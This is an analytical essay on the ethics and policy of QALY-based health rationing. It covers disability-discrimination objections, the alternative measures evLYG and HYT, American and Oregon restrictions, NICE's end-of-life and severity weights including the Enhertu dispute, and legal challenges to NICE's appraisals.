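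Broome (1993) offers a more convincing defence in *Qalys*, arguing that QALYs measure benefit and that anyone using them has to consider fairness separately. On this view, 6 and 10 may be good estimates of how much each patient gains, but a health service could still act wrongly by ranking patients on those numbers alone.

### The National Council on Disability's case

In August 2018, the argument spread to commercial drug coverage in the United States. CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers, offered some employers the option of not covering new drugs that cost more than $100,000 per QALY. It would use figures from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. Ninety patient and disability groups signed a letter of protest.

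The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the president and Congress, sided with the protesters in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019). It urged Congress to ban the use of QALYs in Medicaid and in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans.

Its main example concerns two invented patients, Connie and Bill, who both use wheelchairs, have a utility of 0.5 and have four years to live. Connie's drug would let her live for twenty years in the same condition. Bill's would let him live for twenty years and cure him. Connie gains (20 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = 8 QALYs and Bill gains (20 × 1) − (4 × 0.5) = 18. If the drugs cost the same and the insurer can afford only one, it will choose Bill's.

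Bill's drug does more than Connie's, so comparing them isn't a clean test of discrimination. Ten of his 18 QALYs come from the cure. A fairer comparison would be between Connie and a patient who was never disabled and whose drug also extends life from four years to twenty. That patient gains 16 QALYs, twice as many as Connie, although both drugs add 16 years of life.

The council's argument is stronger for people whose utility is zero or below. A drug that keeps them alive without improving their health adds no QALYs, so it can't be cost-effective even at a trivial price. The public might well assign a utility that low to a life that the person living it wants to continue. In one British survey that the council cites, 24% of people said that needing a wheelchair for the rest of their lives would be worse than death.

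The council's cystic fibrosis case fits its argument less well. Patients in the trials of Orkambi, a drug that treats the underlying defect, rated their health so highly that their median utility was 1. NICE therefore had almost no improvement in quality of life to count, and estimated the cost at £218,000 to £349,000 per QALY. ICER instead used utilities based on lung function, from 0.625 to 0.92, and estimated $890,700 per QALY. The council blames the "QALY trap", which is what some bioethicists call the conflict described in the last section, between extending life and improving it.

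The trap is real, but the price was a much bigger obstacle. NICE's lower estimate of the cost per QALY was more than seven times the £30,000 threshold, and no plausible change in utility values would have closed that gap. The NHS offered less than £10,000 per patient a year, and the manufacturer refused. They reached a deal in October 2019, shortly before the council published its report.

The council bases its finding of discrimination on concerns from the people it consulted, bioethicists' arguments, and patients' difficulty getting treatments in countries that use QALYs. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the quality weights from that of high prices. A drug can fail a cost-effectiveness test because its patients are disabled, because its maker charges too much, or both.

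ICER replied that cost-effectiveness analysis should never discriminate against disabled people, but that throwing out quality-of-life measures "is to reject patients' lived experience". A payer that counts only years of life assigns no value to a drug that keeps someone with multiple sclerosis walking, unless the drug also delays death, and disabled people have the most to lose from this.

The council suggests other measures, such as the cost per remission in rheumatoid arthritis. An insurer can use these to compare two arthritis drugs, but not to compare an arthritis drug with one for cystic fibrosis. The council also recommends scoring each kind of benefit separately and weighting the scores. That would let an insurer count benefits the QALY misses, although someone would still have to decide how much relief from pain is worth a year of life. The council accepts that no single alternative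 does everything the QALY does.

### Counting every added year equally

In December 2018 ICER said it would report a second measure beside the QALY, the equal value of life years gained, or evLYG. Anirban Basu, a health economist, and colleagues proposed another, health years in total, or HYT. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, set out the formulas for both. They are easiest to follow for a patient whose health stays constant. Suppose the patient would live $L_0$ years at utility $q_0$ under current care, and a longer time, $L_1$ years, at utility $q_1$ with the new treatment:

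$$\text{QALYs gained} = (L_1 - L_0)\,q_1 + L_0\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

$$\text{evLYG} = (L_1 - L_0) + L_0\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

$$\text{HYT gained} = (L_1 - L_0) + L_1\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

In each line, the first term counts added years and the second counts better health. The evLYG counts every added year as 1, whatever the patient's health, and counts better health only in the years the patient would have lived without treatment. HYT also counts each added year as 1, but it counts better health in the added years too. If a treatment doesn't extend life, both measures give the same result as ordinary QALYs.

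| Drug that extends life from 4 years to 20 | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connie, at 0.5 throughout | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| A patient in full health throughout | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Bill, at 0.5 and then cured | 18 | 18 | 26 |

Both measures give Connie the same score as the patient who was never disabled, as intended. But the evLYG gives Bill's drug only two more points than Connie's, even though it cures him for twenty years. If payers used the evLYG alone, a company that could turn Connie's drug into Bill's would earn only an eighth more. Basu proposed HYT to address this problem.

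The evLYG changed little in one early use. The council reports ICER's figures for Spinraza, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, in babies with no symptoms yet. A fair price for the first year was $72,000 to $130,000 using QALYs and $83,000 to $145,000 using the evLYG, while the manufacturer was charging $750,000. ICER gave payers no guidance on which range to use.

### How the new measures contradict themselves

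Suppose patients with some disease live for one year at 0.2 under current care. Drug A gives them ten years at 0.9, and drug B gives them twelve years at 0.65. (The figures are invented, but the reversal is the kind that Lakdawalla and Doctor found.)

| Comparison | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against current care | 8.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| B against current care | 7.6 | 11.45 | 16.4 |
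| B against A | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

On QALYs, A is better whether the drugs are compared with each other or with current care. On both new measures, B improves more on current care than A does, but A is better when the two are compared directly. A health service using either new measure would choose B if it compared each drug with current care. If it had already adopted A, it would refuse to replace it with B, even for free.

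The contradiction arises because the evLYG counts quality over a different number of years depending on the comparison. It counts B's poorer quality for only one year when B is compared with current care, because patients on current care would have died after that. It counts the difference in quality for ten years when B is compared with A.

Paulden, Sampson and colleagues found in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* that HYT can also reverse its ranking of two drugs when a third is added. If drug B's utility is changed to 0.75, it beats A by 0.2. Suppose drug C then becomes available, which keeps patients alive for twenty years at a utility of 0.1. HYT counts differences in quality over the longest life on offer, so the difference in quality between A and B now counts for twenty years instead of twelve. A then beats B by 1, even though C ranks well below both. HYT also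 requires analysts to assign untreated patients a quality of life for years in which they would have been dead.

Basu defended HYT in a letter, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*. According to ISPOR's *Confronting the Backlash Against QALYs* (2024), he accepts that HYT may break some axioms of rational choice but argues that it may still reflect patients' preferences better than QALYs do. People's preferences do often break those axioms. But the defence works only if HYT breaks them in the same ways, and it is hard to believe that patients change their minds about A and B because of C.

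Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer a third measure, called GRACE, which compares patients' health after treatment with their own health before they fell ill. Someone whose health has been rated 0.6 for years, who catches pneumonia and recovers to 0.6, gets full credit for every added year, under assumptions about attitudes to risk that they consider plausible. Harris's accident victim would still lose out, because he was healthy before the accident. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that GRACE doesn't prevent discrimination in every case.

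### Alice and Beth

Beckstead and Ord argue in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that every repair will run into this kind of trouble. Alice and Beth are both 20 and will soon die of the same disease unless a hospital treats them, but it can treat only one.

| Option | Who lives | Years | Health | QALYs, with blindness at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 | Blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 | Blind | 30 |
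| Z | Beth | 35 | Full health | 35 |

After careful thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Choosing X over Y would mean preferring a smaller benefit to a larger one of the same kind. Choosing Y over Z would force an outcome on Beth that she likes less, without helping anyone. Choosing Z over X would pass over Alice, who would live longer, only because she would be blind.

Avoiding all three means preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, which is circular. Someone with these preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. Any ranking must therefore have at least one of four faults: it puts smaller benefits above larger ones, overrides a patient for no gain, discriminates against a disabled patient, or is circular.

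QALYs rank Z first and so discriminate against Alice. Both women would die very soon without treatment, so the evLYG counts only the years of life gained and ranks Y above Z, against Beth's wishes. A pricing system based on the evLYG would therefore pay more for the drug that patients like less.

If the right to treatment goes to whoever could gain the most years, and that person then chooses, an option nobody would use can change who is treated. With all three options available, Beth wins the right and chooses Z. Beckstead and Ord imagine that the vial for Y breaks just as the doctor is about to inject her. Without Y, Beth can gain only 35 years, so the doctor has to treat Alice instead. Lotteries don't solve the problem, because a lottery that avoids the first three results must let treatments nobody wants change people's odds.

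Beckstead and Ord think this makes QALYs considerably more plausible than their critics allow. Alice's case alone is indeed not enough to refute QALYs, but their argument doesn't show that passing her over is the least bad of the four. A society might reasonably accept some inefficiency to avoid telling disabled people that their survival is worth less.

### What American law forbids

Congress and federal officials have restricted QALYs three times, and Oregon has gone further than any of the federal rules.

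| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Medicare and a federally funded research institute, PCORI | Using cost per QALY as a threshold |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | The agency that negotiates Medicare drug prices | Treating longer life as worth less for people who are elderly, disabled or terminally ill |
| Federal disability rule, 2024 | Health programmes that receive federal money | Limiting care by discounting the value of life extension because of disability |
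| Oregon's SB 1508, 2024 | The state's Medicaid agency and its commission | Relying on any measure that values a year in perfect health above a year in worse health |

The 2010 law did not restrict the use of QALYs by state Medicaid programmes or private insurers. In April 2018 a New York review board voted to recommend cutting Medicaid's payments for Orkambi by 70%, to bring the drug's cost down to $150,000 per QALY. The 2024 rule covers much of what the 2010 law left out.

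The federal health department's rule (HHS 2024) took effect on 8 July 2024. Texas and sixteen other states sued that September to overturn it, mainly over what it said about gender dysphoria and care outside institutions. In April 2025 the department said the passage on gender dysphoria, in the rule's introduction, had no legal force. It did not change the provision on valuing life.

The two later federal rules closely match the objection because they concern extending life. Under them, a payer can still use utility values to work out what pain relief is worth, and the evLYG appears to comply with both rules. SB 1508 is much broader. Read literally, its definition also covers the evLYG and HYT, since both give extra credit for bringing a patient closer to full health.

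### Who wanted the bans

Disability advocates had opposed QALYs for more than twenty years by the time of the council's report. The National Council on Independent Living's *Resolution Opposing the Use of QALYs (Quality Adjusted Life Years)* (2020) objects that the measure values a year of disabled life less than a year of nondisabled life. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), a coalition that campaigns against QALYs, notes that senators from both parties supported the 2010 restrictions and that the Democratic Party's platform later included a statement against QALYs.

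Drug companies were on the same side as the disability advocates. PIPC's chairman attacked the CVS plan in 2018, as did Robert Dubois of the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research body funded by the industry. PhRMA, the companies' American trade association, has been a member of PIPC. The companies have an interest in opposing QALYs because an insurer that can't cite a cost per QALY has a weaker argument for a lower price. This doesn't make the disability argument wrong, and advocates were making it long before CVS acted. But the companies' interest may help explain why the bans remove a measure without replacing it.

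### "Redact, report, insulate"

Oregon's legislators received the National Council on Disability's report as public testimony in 2023. They passed SB 1508 in February 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) bars the commission from relying on a banned measure directly, or on research that relies on one. The commission may use a study that merely mentions QALYs if a staff member who is trained in spotting bias and isn't working on the treatment in question confirms that QALYs did not influence any conclusion the staff relied on. Staff must then black out every reference to them before the commissioners see the study. The commission may still use trial patients' own ratings of their pain or physical function.

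Gingerich (2024), the commission's director, explained in *Changes to HERC statute* how the commission would comply. His slides summed up the plan as "Redact, report, insulate". Staff would redact QALYs from research articles in the meeting papers, report on how the commission had used QALYs in the past, and keep them out of staff summaries and recommendations. He accepted that QALYs, used carelessly, give lower scores to people who will not return to perfect health, and that the ranked list had used a similar concept.

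His slides also reported that when the commission examined its recent uses of QALYs, most had supported wider coverage. This is plausible, because a study showing that a treatment is good value is an argument for paying for it. If the finding is right, the redactions will mostly cover evidence that helped patients. However, the commission was judging its own work, and the remaining uses may include the cases that worried advocates. The law requires the commission to publish an assessment of how its past use of these measures affected disabled and chronically ill people's access to care, and to invite comments on it.

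SB 1508 still requires the commission to consider cost-effectiveness. If it is comparing a drug that relieves muscle spasms with one that adds a few months of life, the commissioners may look at the prices, the survival figures and the patients' pain scores, but they cannot use a study that puts pain and survival on one scale. They have to use their own judgment to weigh pain against survival, much as their predecessors did after the federal refusal of 1992.

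The commission can't turn a treatment down because a general survey rated life in a wheelchair at 0.6, and it has to give treatment-specific reasons that a disabled patient can dispute. But a commissioner who privately thinks that life in a wheelchair is worth 0.6, or 0.3, can vote accordingly, and nobody will see the number. Hospitals that remove race from a medical formula face the same difficulty, because they still have to decide what the formula should do.

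Other parts of SB 1508 may do more good than the redactions. The commission can no longer hear expert evidence in private. It must use more than one supplier of research, disclose who funds them, and let the public comment on the choice. It must also consider research into which outcomes matter most to disabled people with the disease in question. Gingerich planned an advisory panel with a majority of disabled members, to begin meeting in 2025 after several listening sessions. Such a panel can tell the commission what its evidence has missed.

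## Should the dying, the severely ill or the rare case count for more?

Oregon's SB 1508 removed the QALY from the commission's decisions, while NICE kept it and, from 2009, added exceptions to the rule that every QALY counts the same. Each exception lets the NHS pay more for the same health gain when it goes to certain patients, which leaves less money for everyone else's care.

### The last months of life

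In August 2008 NICE provisionally refused four drugs for advanced kidney cancer, which could add months of life but cost far more per QALY than it usually accepted. Patients and cancer doctors protested, and in January 2009 NICE told its committees to be more generous to drugs for dying patients. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues give the main criteria in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*. The drug had to extend life by at least three months in patients with less than 24 months to live. Committees could then accept up to £50,000 per QALY. Since the usual upper limit was £30,000, that implies a weight of about 1.7 on these patients' QALYs.

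*NICE's new methods* reports an estimate that, between 2009 and 2011, drugs that passed under the rule gave late-stage cancer patients 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. The lower and upper figures for the loss are the QALYs that roughly £550 million buys at £30,000 and £20,000 each. At the York team's figure of £12,936, the same money would have bought about 42,500.

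Multiplying the 12,401 by 1.7 gives about 21,100, which falls inside the estimated range of losses. So the rule's gains roughly matched its losses if you accept both the 1.7 and NICE's old threshold, but NICE had derived neither from evidence. Committees applied the rule in 19% of appraisals between 2011 and 2019, which is a lot for one NICE reserved for "exceptional circumstances".

### A separate fund and a separate limit

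The Cancer Drugs Fund went further by bypassing the calculation altogether. The Conservatives had promised it before the 2010 election, and from April 2011 the government set aside £200 million a year for cancer drugs that NICE had refused or not yet assessed. Patients with heart failure or schizophrenia had no such fund. The cancer fund overspent, and NHS England and NICE reformed it in 2016. It now pays for promising drugs only while researchers collect more evidence, and for newly recommended ones only until routine funding starts.

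NICE assesses treatments for very rare diseases separately, with a limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. The limit starts to rise once each patient gains more than 10 QALYs and reaches £300,000 at 30. NICE justifies the higher limit by the difficulty of developing medicines, and gathering evidence on them, for so few patients. That is a reason why the drugs are expensive, but it doesn't show that the patients need them more, since someone with a common disease can be just as ill. At £300,000 per QALY, £10 million buys 33 QALYs, compared with 667 from existing services at the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY.

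A drug that just misses this route can cost at most £59,500 per QALY, even with the highest severity weight and the top of the new standard range, while the limit for one that just qualifies starts at £100,000. Two managers at Ascendis Pharma, which develops drugs for rare diseases, complain in pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line* that many treatments fall into this gap. They want NICE to weigh need and fairness alongside cost-effectiveness, but they don't say how much health other patients should give up for this.

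The public doesn't seem to have wanted any of these three exceptions. In a web survey, Linley and Hughes (2013, *Societal views on NICE, Cancer Drugs Fund and value-based pricing criteria for prioritising medicines*) asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed sum between groups of patients who differed in one respect at a time. Respondents favoured severe diseases and diseases without good treatments, but did not support a premium for the end of life, special funding for rare diseases or a separate fund for cancer.

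The survey's respondents might still have signed a petition for a kidney cancer drug, because the survey asked about groups, while the rule of rescue concerns identifiable patients. Oregon's commissioners built that rule into their categories. NICE forbids it, but the end-of-life criteria gave many patients what the rule would have given them.

### How NICE measures severity

When NICE reviewed its methods before 2022, it found limited evidence that people value extra life more at the end of life than at other times. It found better evidence that they give priority to severe illness, including illness that greatly reduces quality of life. In January 2022 it replaced the end-of-life criteria with the severity modifier.

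The first worked example used both of NICE's measures of severity, which Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, writes as formulas. $Q_h$ is the future QALYs of comparable people in the general population, and $Q_c$ is those of patients under current care:

$$\text{absolute shortfall} = Q_h - Q_c \qquad\qquad \text{proportional shortfall} = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h}$$

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
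|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 QALYs | Under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 95% |

Wailoo illustrates the formulas with patients aged 20 who would have lived to 80 in full health. With their illness, they will live to 70 at a utility of 0.5. They lose 35 of their 60 QALYs, or 58%. NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs, or 53%. The patients get a weight of 1.2 on the absolute measure but would get no extra weight on the proportional one.

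Older patients, by contrast, can realistically get extra weight only through the proportional measure. A group aged 62, two-thirds of them men, can expect 12.69 discounted QALYs in ordinary health, so they would have to lose nearly all of that to lose 12.

Using two measures lets patients of any age qualify for the modifier, but younger patients can qualify after losing a smaller share of their expected QALYs. Wailoo and colleagues show that a five-year-old can qualify after losing about half of the QALYs other children expect, with more than 12.5 still remaining, while a 62-year-old has to lose 85%. In the appraisals NICE used to design and check the modifier, every group that lost more than 18 QALYs had a starting age below 20. Many people would give priority to children anyway, but NICE presents the weight as a measure of severity, and the preference for the young results from measuring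 the loss by subtraction.

The calculation also leaves out past ill health, so someone who has had a painful disease since childhood gets no extra priority for the years they have already lived with it.

### On either side of a cut-off

For the 62-year-olds, the 85% cut-off falls where current care gives them 15% of 12.69, or about 1.9 QALYs. Suppose four groups of this age have different cancers, and a new drug would give each of them an extra half a QALY. The last column is the most the NHS would pay per patient, over the cost of current care, at £35,000 per weighted QALY. (The four groups are invented.)

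| QALYs under current care | Proportional shortfall | Weight | Highest acceptable extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 84.6% | 1 | £17,500 |
| 1.85 | 85.4% | 1.2 | £21,000 |
| 0.65 | 94.9% | 1.2 | £21,000 |
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 1.7 | £29,750 |

The NHS would pay a fifth more to help the second group than the first, although the two differ by only a tenth of a QALY, or about five weeks of healthy life. It would pay the same for the middle two groups, even though the difference between them is twelve times as large. At the upper cut-off, a difference of less than three weeks of healthy life adds £8,750 to the price.

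A weight that rose smoothly with the shortfall would avoid these jumps. It would also reduce another odd effect, which is that the new drug loses its weight if a cheap older drug improves current care from 1.85 QALYs to 1.95, even though the new drug adds just as much health as before.

Dabrafenib with trametinib, for a type of advanced lung cancer, would probably have qualified as an end-of-life treatment, but its patients' shortfall was marginally below the lower cut-off of 85%, so it got no extra weight. NICE recommended it anyway.

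### "Opportunity cost neutral"

NICE can't make a change that raises NHS costs without the health department's agreement, so the modifier had to cost no more than the rule it replaced. NICE therefore looked for cut-offs and weights that would have given about the same average weight as the old rule across 364 past decisions. The average was 1.125 under the old rule and would have been 1.119 under the new one.

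So the budget, not a survey, determined the 1.2 and 1.7 weights. Because the average was fixed, NICE could include more diseases only by giving many dying patients less. The average is also a crude measure of cost, because a drug for 200 people counts as much as one for 20,000.

NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) examined 91 decisions published up to July 2024. The average weight was 1.125, almost the same as the 1.122 under the old end-of-life rule in an enlarged historical sample. Committees gave extra weight in 35% of decisions, twice the earlier share, including decisions on diseases such as cystic fibrosis and hepatitis D that the old rule would have excluded. But of the 22 decisions that would have met the end-of-life criteria, only seven got the full weight of 1.7, while 14 got 1.2 and one got no extra weight.

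The ABPI had found a lower average weight in its own data. It counted each appraisal once, while NICE counted each decision, and one appraisal can contain several decisions about different groups of patients. When NICE recalculated by appraisal, the average was 1.102, compared with 1.157 under the old rule, so the extra weight above 1 was about a third smaller. NICE replied that it had designed the modifier by counting decisions and should test it the same way.

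This is a fair answer about consistency, but another figure in the review is harder for NICE to dismiss. Under the old criteria, the same 91 decisions would have had an average weight of about 1.169, because more of them concerned dying patients. NICE thinks this is probably an overestimate. At face value, the new rule gave about a quarter less extra weight than the old one would have. The modifier probably cost no more than its predecessor, as the department required, and may well have cost less.

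NICE also relies on its approval rates, which rose from 75% to 80% for cancer drugs and from 88% to 90% for others. (The overall rate rose by only one point because the later sample contained more cancer drugs, which NICE refuses more often.) These rates are weak evidence that patients lost nothing. The approvals include drugs whose makers cut the price because of a lower weight, and drugs that would have passed under either rule. NICE estimates that detecting a change of 0.05 in the average weight would take more than 400 decisions.

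The board left the modifier unchanged in September 2024. It agreed to start an investigation if the running average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

### The breast cancer drug

By then the modifier had become publicly controversial because of Enhertu, a drug from Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, patients with a type of the disease called HER2-low lived for a median of 23.9 months on Enhertu and 17.5 months on chemotherapy. NICE refused it for these patients in July 2024.

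NICE's *Committee discussion* explains the refusal. The company and the outside reviewers both calculated a shortfall that gave a weight of 1.2. Some people who responded to the draft asked for a higher weight, and the committee answered that the manual sets the method. The committee was willing to accept about £30,000 per weighted QALY, but its preferred estimate was "considerably higher".

Much of the gap came from a disagreement about survival. The company assumed that Enhertu would keep reducing the risk of death for more than ten years. The committee found this implausible because almost all patients would have stopped the drug, and their cancer would have progressed, long before then. Under the company's assumptions, the drug cost less than £30,000 per QALY with the 1.2 weight.

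NICE blamed the price, saying that it and NHS England had been as flexible as they could but had received no new offer. The companies said NICE had misclassified a fatal disease as one of medium severity. They argued that the severity modifier "stands in the way" of access, and pointed to 19 other European countries that paid for Enhertu, according to Fierce Pharma's *England's NICE turns down cancer drug Enhertu—again—amid pricing stalemate*. Breast Cancer Now's *We respond to NICE Board decision to not make changes* calls the modifier "pivotal" to the refusal. Further talks failed despite a petition and the health secretary's intervention, and the charity then faulted NICE, NHS England and both companies.

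Enhertu appears to meet both criteria of the old rule, since patients on chemotherapy lived less than 24 months and the drug added more than three months. The old limit of £50,000 per QALY is equivalent to about £41,700 per QALY with a weight of 1.2. The change of rule therefore decided the outcome if the committee's weighted estimate, which is confidential, was between £30,000 and £41,700, and made no difference if it was higher.

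NICE says nobody can presume that Enhertu would have got the full 1.7, because committees sometimes gave less. But that contradicts the assumption in its own review. The review's average of 1.122 for the old rule is what results from giving 1.7 to all 81 qualifying decisions in the historical sample and 1 to the other 382. If committees often gave less, the old rule's true average was below 1.122, and the modifier was more generous than neutral. If they didn't, Enhertu would probably have got the full 1.7.

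In September 2026 NICE recommended Enhertu for about 1,000 patients in England, three years after Scotland began to pay for it. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) reports that the higher threshold and the new value set both contributed. Together they raised the old £30,000 limit to the equivalent of £39,400 for an average cancer drug, nearly as much room as the end-of-life rule would have given Enhertu. A lower confidential price may also have helped.

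Ministers had required the modifier to be cost-neutral, but four years later they raised the threshold without that condition. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues contrast the threshold decision with the modifier, which followed a long review of methods and public consultation.

### How severe is severe enough?

The most direct evidence on NICE's cut-offs comes from an OHE survey funded by the ABPI, in which about 1,000 people in England and Wales said where they thought "severe" and "very severe" should begin. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports mean answers of about 50% and 65% of future health lost, compared with NICE's 85% and 95%.

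The researchers also used a person trade-off, in which participants judge how many patients in one group would have to benefit to be worth as much as a given number in another. Someone who values one QALY each for 10 very ill people the same as one QALY each for 15 less ill people gives the very ill a weight of 1.5. According to *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, the median weight rose with severity up to a loss of 65% and then levelled off. It was higher than NICE's weight at almost every level of severity.

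The industry would like NICE to start the extra weight at a lower level of severity. But the levelling-off does not support the jump from 1.2 to 1.7 at 95%, the part of the scale that most benefits patients with terminal cancer. A weight also gives priority to some patients only if others don't get it. If NICE gave extra weight to everyone who loses half their future health and left the threshold where it was, the effect would be much like raising the threshold again. To keep costs level, it would have to lower the weights or the threshold, and many of the patients who now get 1.7 would be worse off.

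NICE accepts that its evidence on the size of the weights is thin. It says that people's answers change with the wording of the question and the definition of severity. Experts it consulted advised using several methods and looking for broad agreement. After holding a public dialogue in 2025, NICE said it would explore whether age and effects on families could count alongside shortfall. It also wants safeguards to ensure that public values guide any redesign more than groups with a financial interest do. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says that the main survey began in January 2026 and will report by the end of 2027, when the 1.2 and 1.7 weights will have been in use for nearly six years.

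### What a fixed multiplier changed

Under the end-of-life rule, committees decided whether a drug qualified and how much of the extra weight to give it. The severity modifier took away most of that choice, as patients found when they asked for a higher weight for Enhertu. But it applies the same test to drugs for different diseases, and anyone with the data can calculate the average weight and argue about it, as the ABPI did. A warning level can also be set for that average, such as 1.10, which was not possible when the weight depended on committees' judgement.

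Companies and reviewers now argue about the inputs instead. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* found 41 appraisals in which the company claimed the modifier. The outside reviewers disagreed at least partly in 15, and in eight of those they thought no extra weight should apply, often because the shortfall fell below a cut-off under their own modelling assumptions. This is better than arguing about who deserves more, because how long patients live on current treatment is at least a factual question. But near a cut-off, a company gains a lot from a slightly worse forecast for patients on current treatment, and outsiders can rarely check the model.

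Committees also use discretion elsewhere in the process. An earlier NICE review had rejected a formal modifier for innovation because it found no good moral or empirical case for one. The Enhertu committee still counted innovation among its reasons for accepting a cost near £30,000 per QALY, when it might have insisted on one closer to £20,000. That allowance could be worth as much as a QALY weight of 1.5, more than the 1.2 applied for the severity of the patients' illness, and there is no formula for it that anyone could dispute.

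## Which ways of contesting the values held up?

The committee that assessed Enhertu accepted a higher cost because the drug was innovative, but no formula determined how much higher. Patients who thought the allowance too small, or anyone who thought it too generous, therefore couldn't contest it by redoing a calculation. Every organisation that rations care makes some judgements of this kind. The most influential account of how to make them legitimately is "accountability for reasonableness", a theory developed by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin.

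### Agreeing on a process instead

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the theory's four conditions:

- Publicity: the public can see both the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons rest on evidence and principles that "fair-minded" people can accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
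- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in response.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

The argument for the theory starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values. Some would give priority to the sickest patients and others to those who would benefit most. No principle that both sides accept will settle the matter, but the health service still has to decide. Daniels and Sabin think that people on the losing side can still accept a decision as legitimate if they can see the reasons, recognise them as the right sort, and contest them. Over time, the public should also learn from the published reasons why limits are necessary.

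The theory has been widely used. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found that 12 of 16 studies evaluating how health bodies set priorities had used it. NICE claimed that following the theory's principles gave its guidance legitimacy, as Syrett (2011) reports in *Health technology appraisal and the courts*. Syrett worries that people treat the theory's four conditions as a checklist and certify any body that meets them as fair, when the conditions were meant to support a wider public debate.

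He also collects the objections, and the most damaging one concerns relevance. Harris's accident victim will survive with paraplegia if doctors treat him. A defender of QALYs thinks the paraplegia is relevant to how much good the treatment does, while Harris thinks it is irrelevant to whether they should save him. Both are fair-minded by Daniels and Sabin's definition. A hospital can publish both arguments and hear an appeal from either side, but it can't rule out either argument without a view about the value of disabled lives, and the process was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

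Someone also has to decide who is fair-minded. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* describes an Israeli committee that refused to include members from patient organisations, arguing mainly that they would be biased. A court agreed that patients should have a say in such decisions, but rejected the appeal because it thought another body already represented them. The committee also published its transcripts late, which made them much less useful to anyone who wanted to object.

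A fair process can't settle the deepest disagreements, but it might still catch mistakes that everyone would recognise, whatever their values. The history of challenges to NICE shows roughly how often it does.

### What judges were willing to decide

Daniels and Sabin wanted organisations to settle disputes internally, because they thought courts "ill-equipped to deliberate about issues of limit-setting". Syrett is more hopeful about courts, and argues that judges can provide the enforcement their theory calls for by making agencies disclose their reasoning and hear the people affected.

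The main test began in November 2006, when NICE restricted three Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderate disease. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs (Aricept) with Pfizer, asked the High Court to overturn the guidance. In August 2007 the court ruled for NICE on five of six claims, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008).

NICE lost the claim about discrimination. Its guidance used scores on a short test of memory and language to decide whose disease was moderate, and these scores can misclassify people who have a learning disability or speak little English. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, a case note from a legal charity, records the judge's finding that nobody had advised the decision-makers about their legal duties, and that they had not properly considered how their decision would affect minority groups. The score was a less accurate proxy for the progress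 of the disease in some patients than in others, which even a perfect estimate of the average cost per QALY would not have revealed.

Eisai appealed a claim it had lost about the economic model behind the refusal. NICE had given the companies only a read-only version of the model, which showed the results of NICE's own assumptions. A working copy would have let them change an assumption, such as how soon patients go into full-time care, and see how the cost per QALY changed. In the first worked example, a change of a tenth in one utility value reversed the order of two treatments. Without rerunning the model, a company can't tell whether a refusal depends on an equally small change.

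New Law Journal reported that NICE said the programs were the intellectual property of the academic teams who had written them. According to LAG's summary, the Court of Appeal ruled in May 2008 that fairness required NICE to release a working copy anyway, and that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness. The Law Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear NICE's appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request (Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*).

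This was a lasting gain, because any company in a later appraisal could ask for the same. But the Alzheimer's patients got little from it at the time, since NICE amended the guidance but kept the restriction. NICE extended the drugs to mild disease in 2011, after an ordinary review that used newer evidence and a new model.

*A model consultation?* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) discusses another dispute that set disclosure against confidentiality, this time between NICE and Servier, the maker of an osteoporosis drug. Servier won in the Court of Appeal in 2010, and NICE had to decide again. The European regulator had relied on results for a subgroup of trial patients, but NICE had discounted those results because researchers picked out the subgroup after the trial. According to a summary of *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, the court held that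 the subgroup might have been an appropriate one and that nobody had adequately explained why it was not.

Syrett describes two similar cases in Australia. The country's drug committee refused to subsidise Viagra partly because men had used an earlier injected treatment far more than its manufacturer had predicted. The appeal court held that the committee should have told Pfizer it was giving weight to this, so that Pfizer could argue that Viagra would be different. GlaxoSmithKline made a similar complaint about reports that patients were wasting its anti-smoking drug, but lost because it had known roughly what worried the committee.

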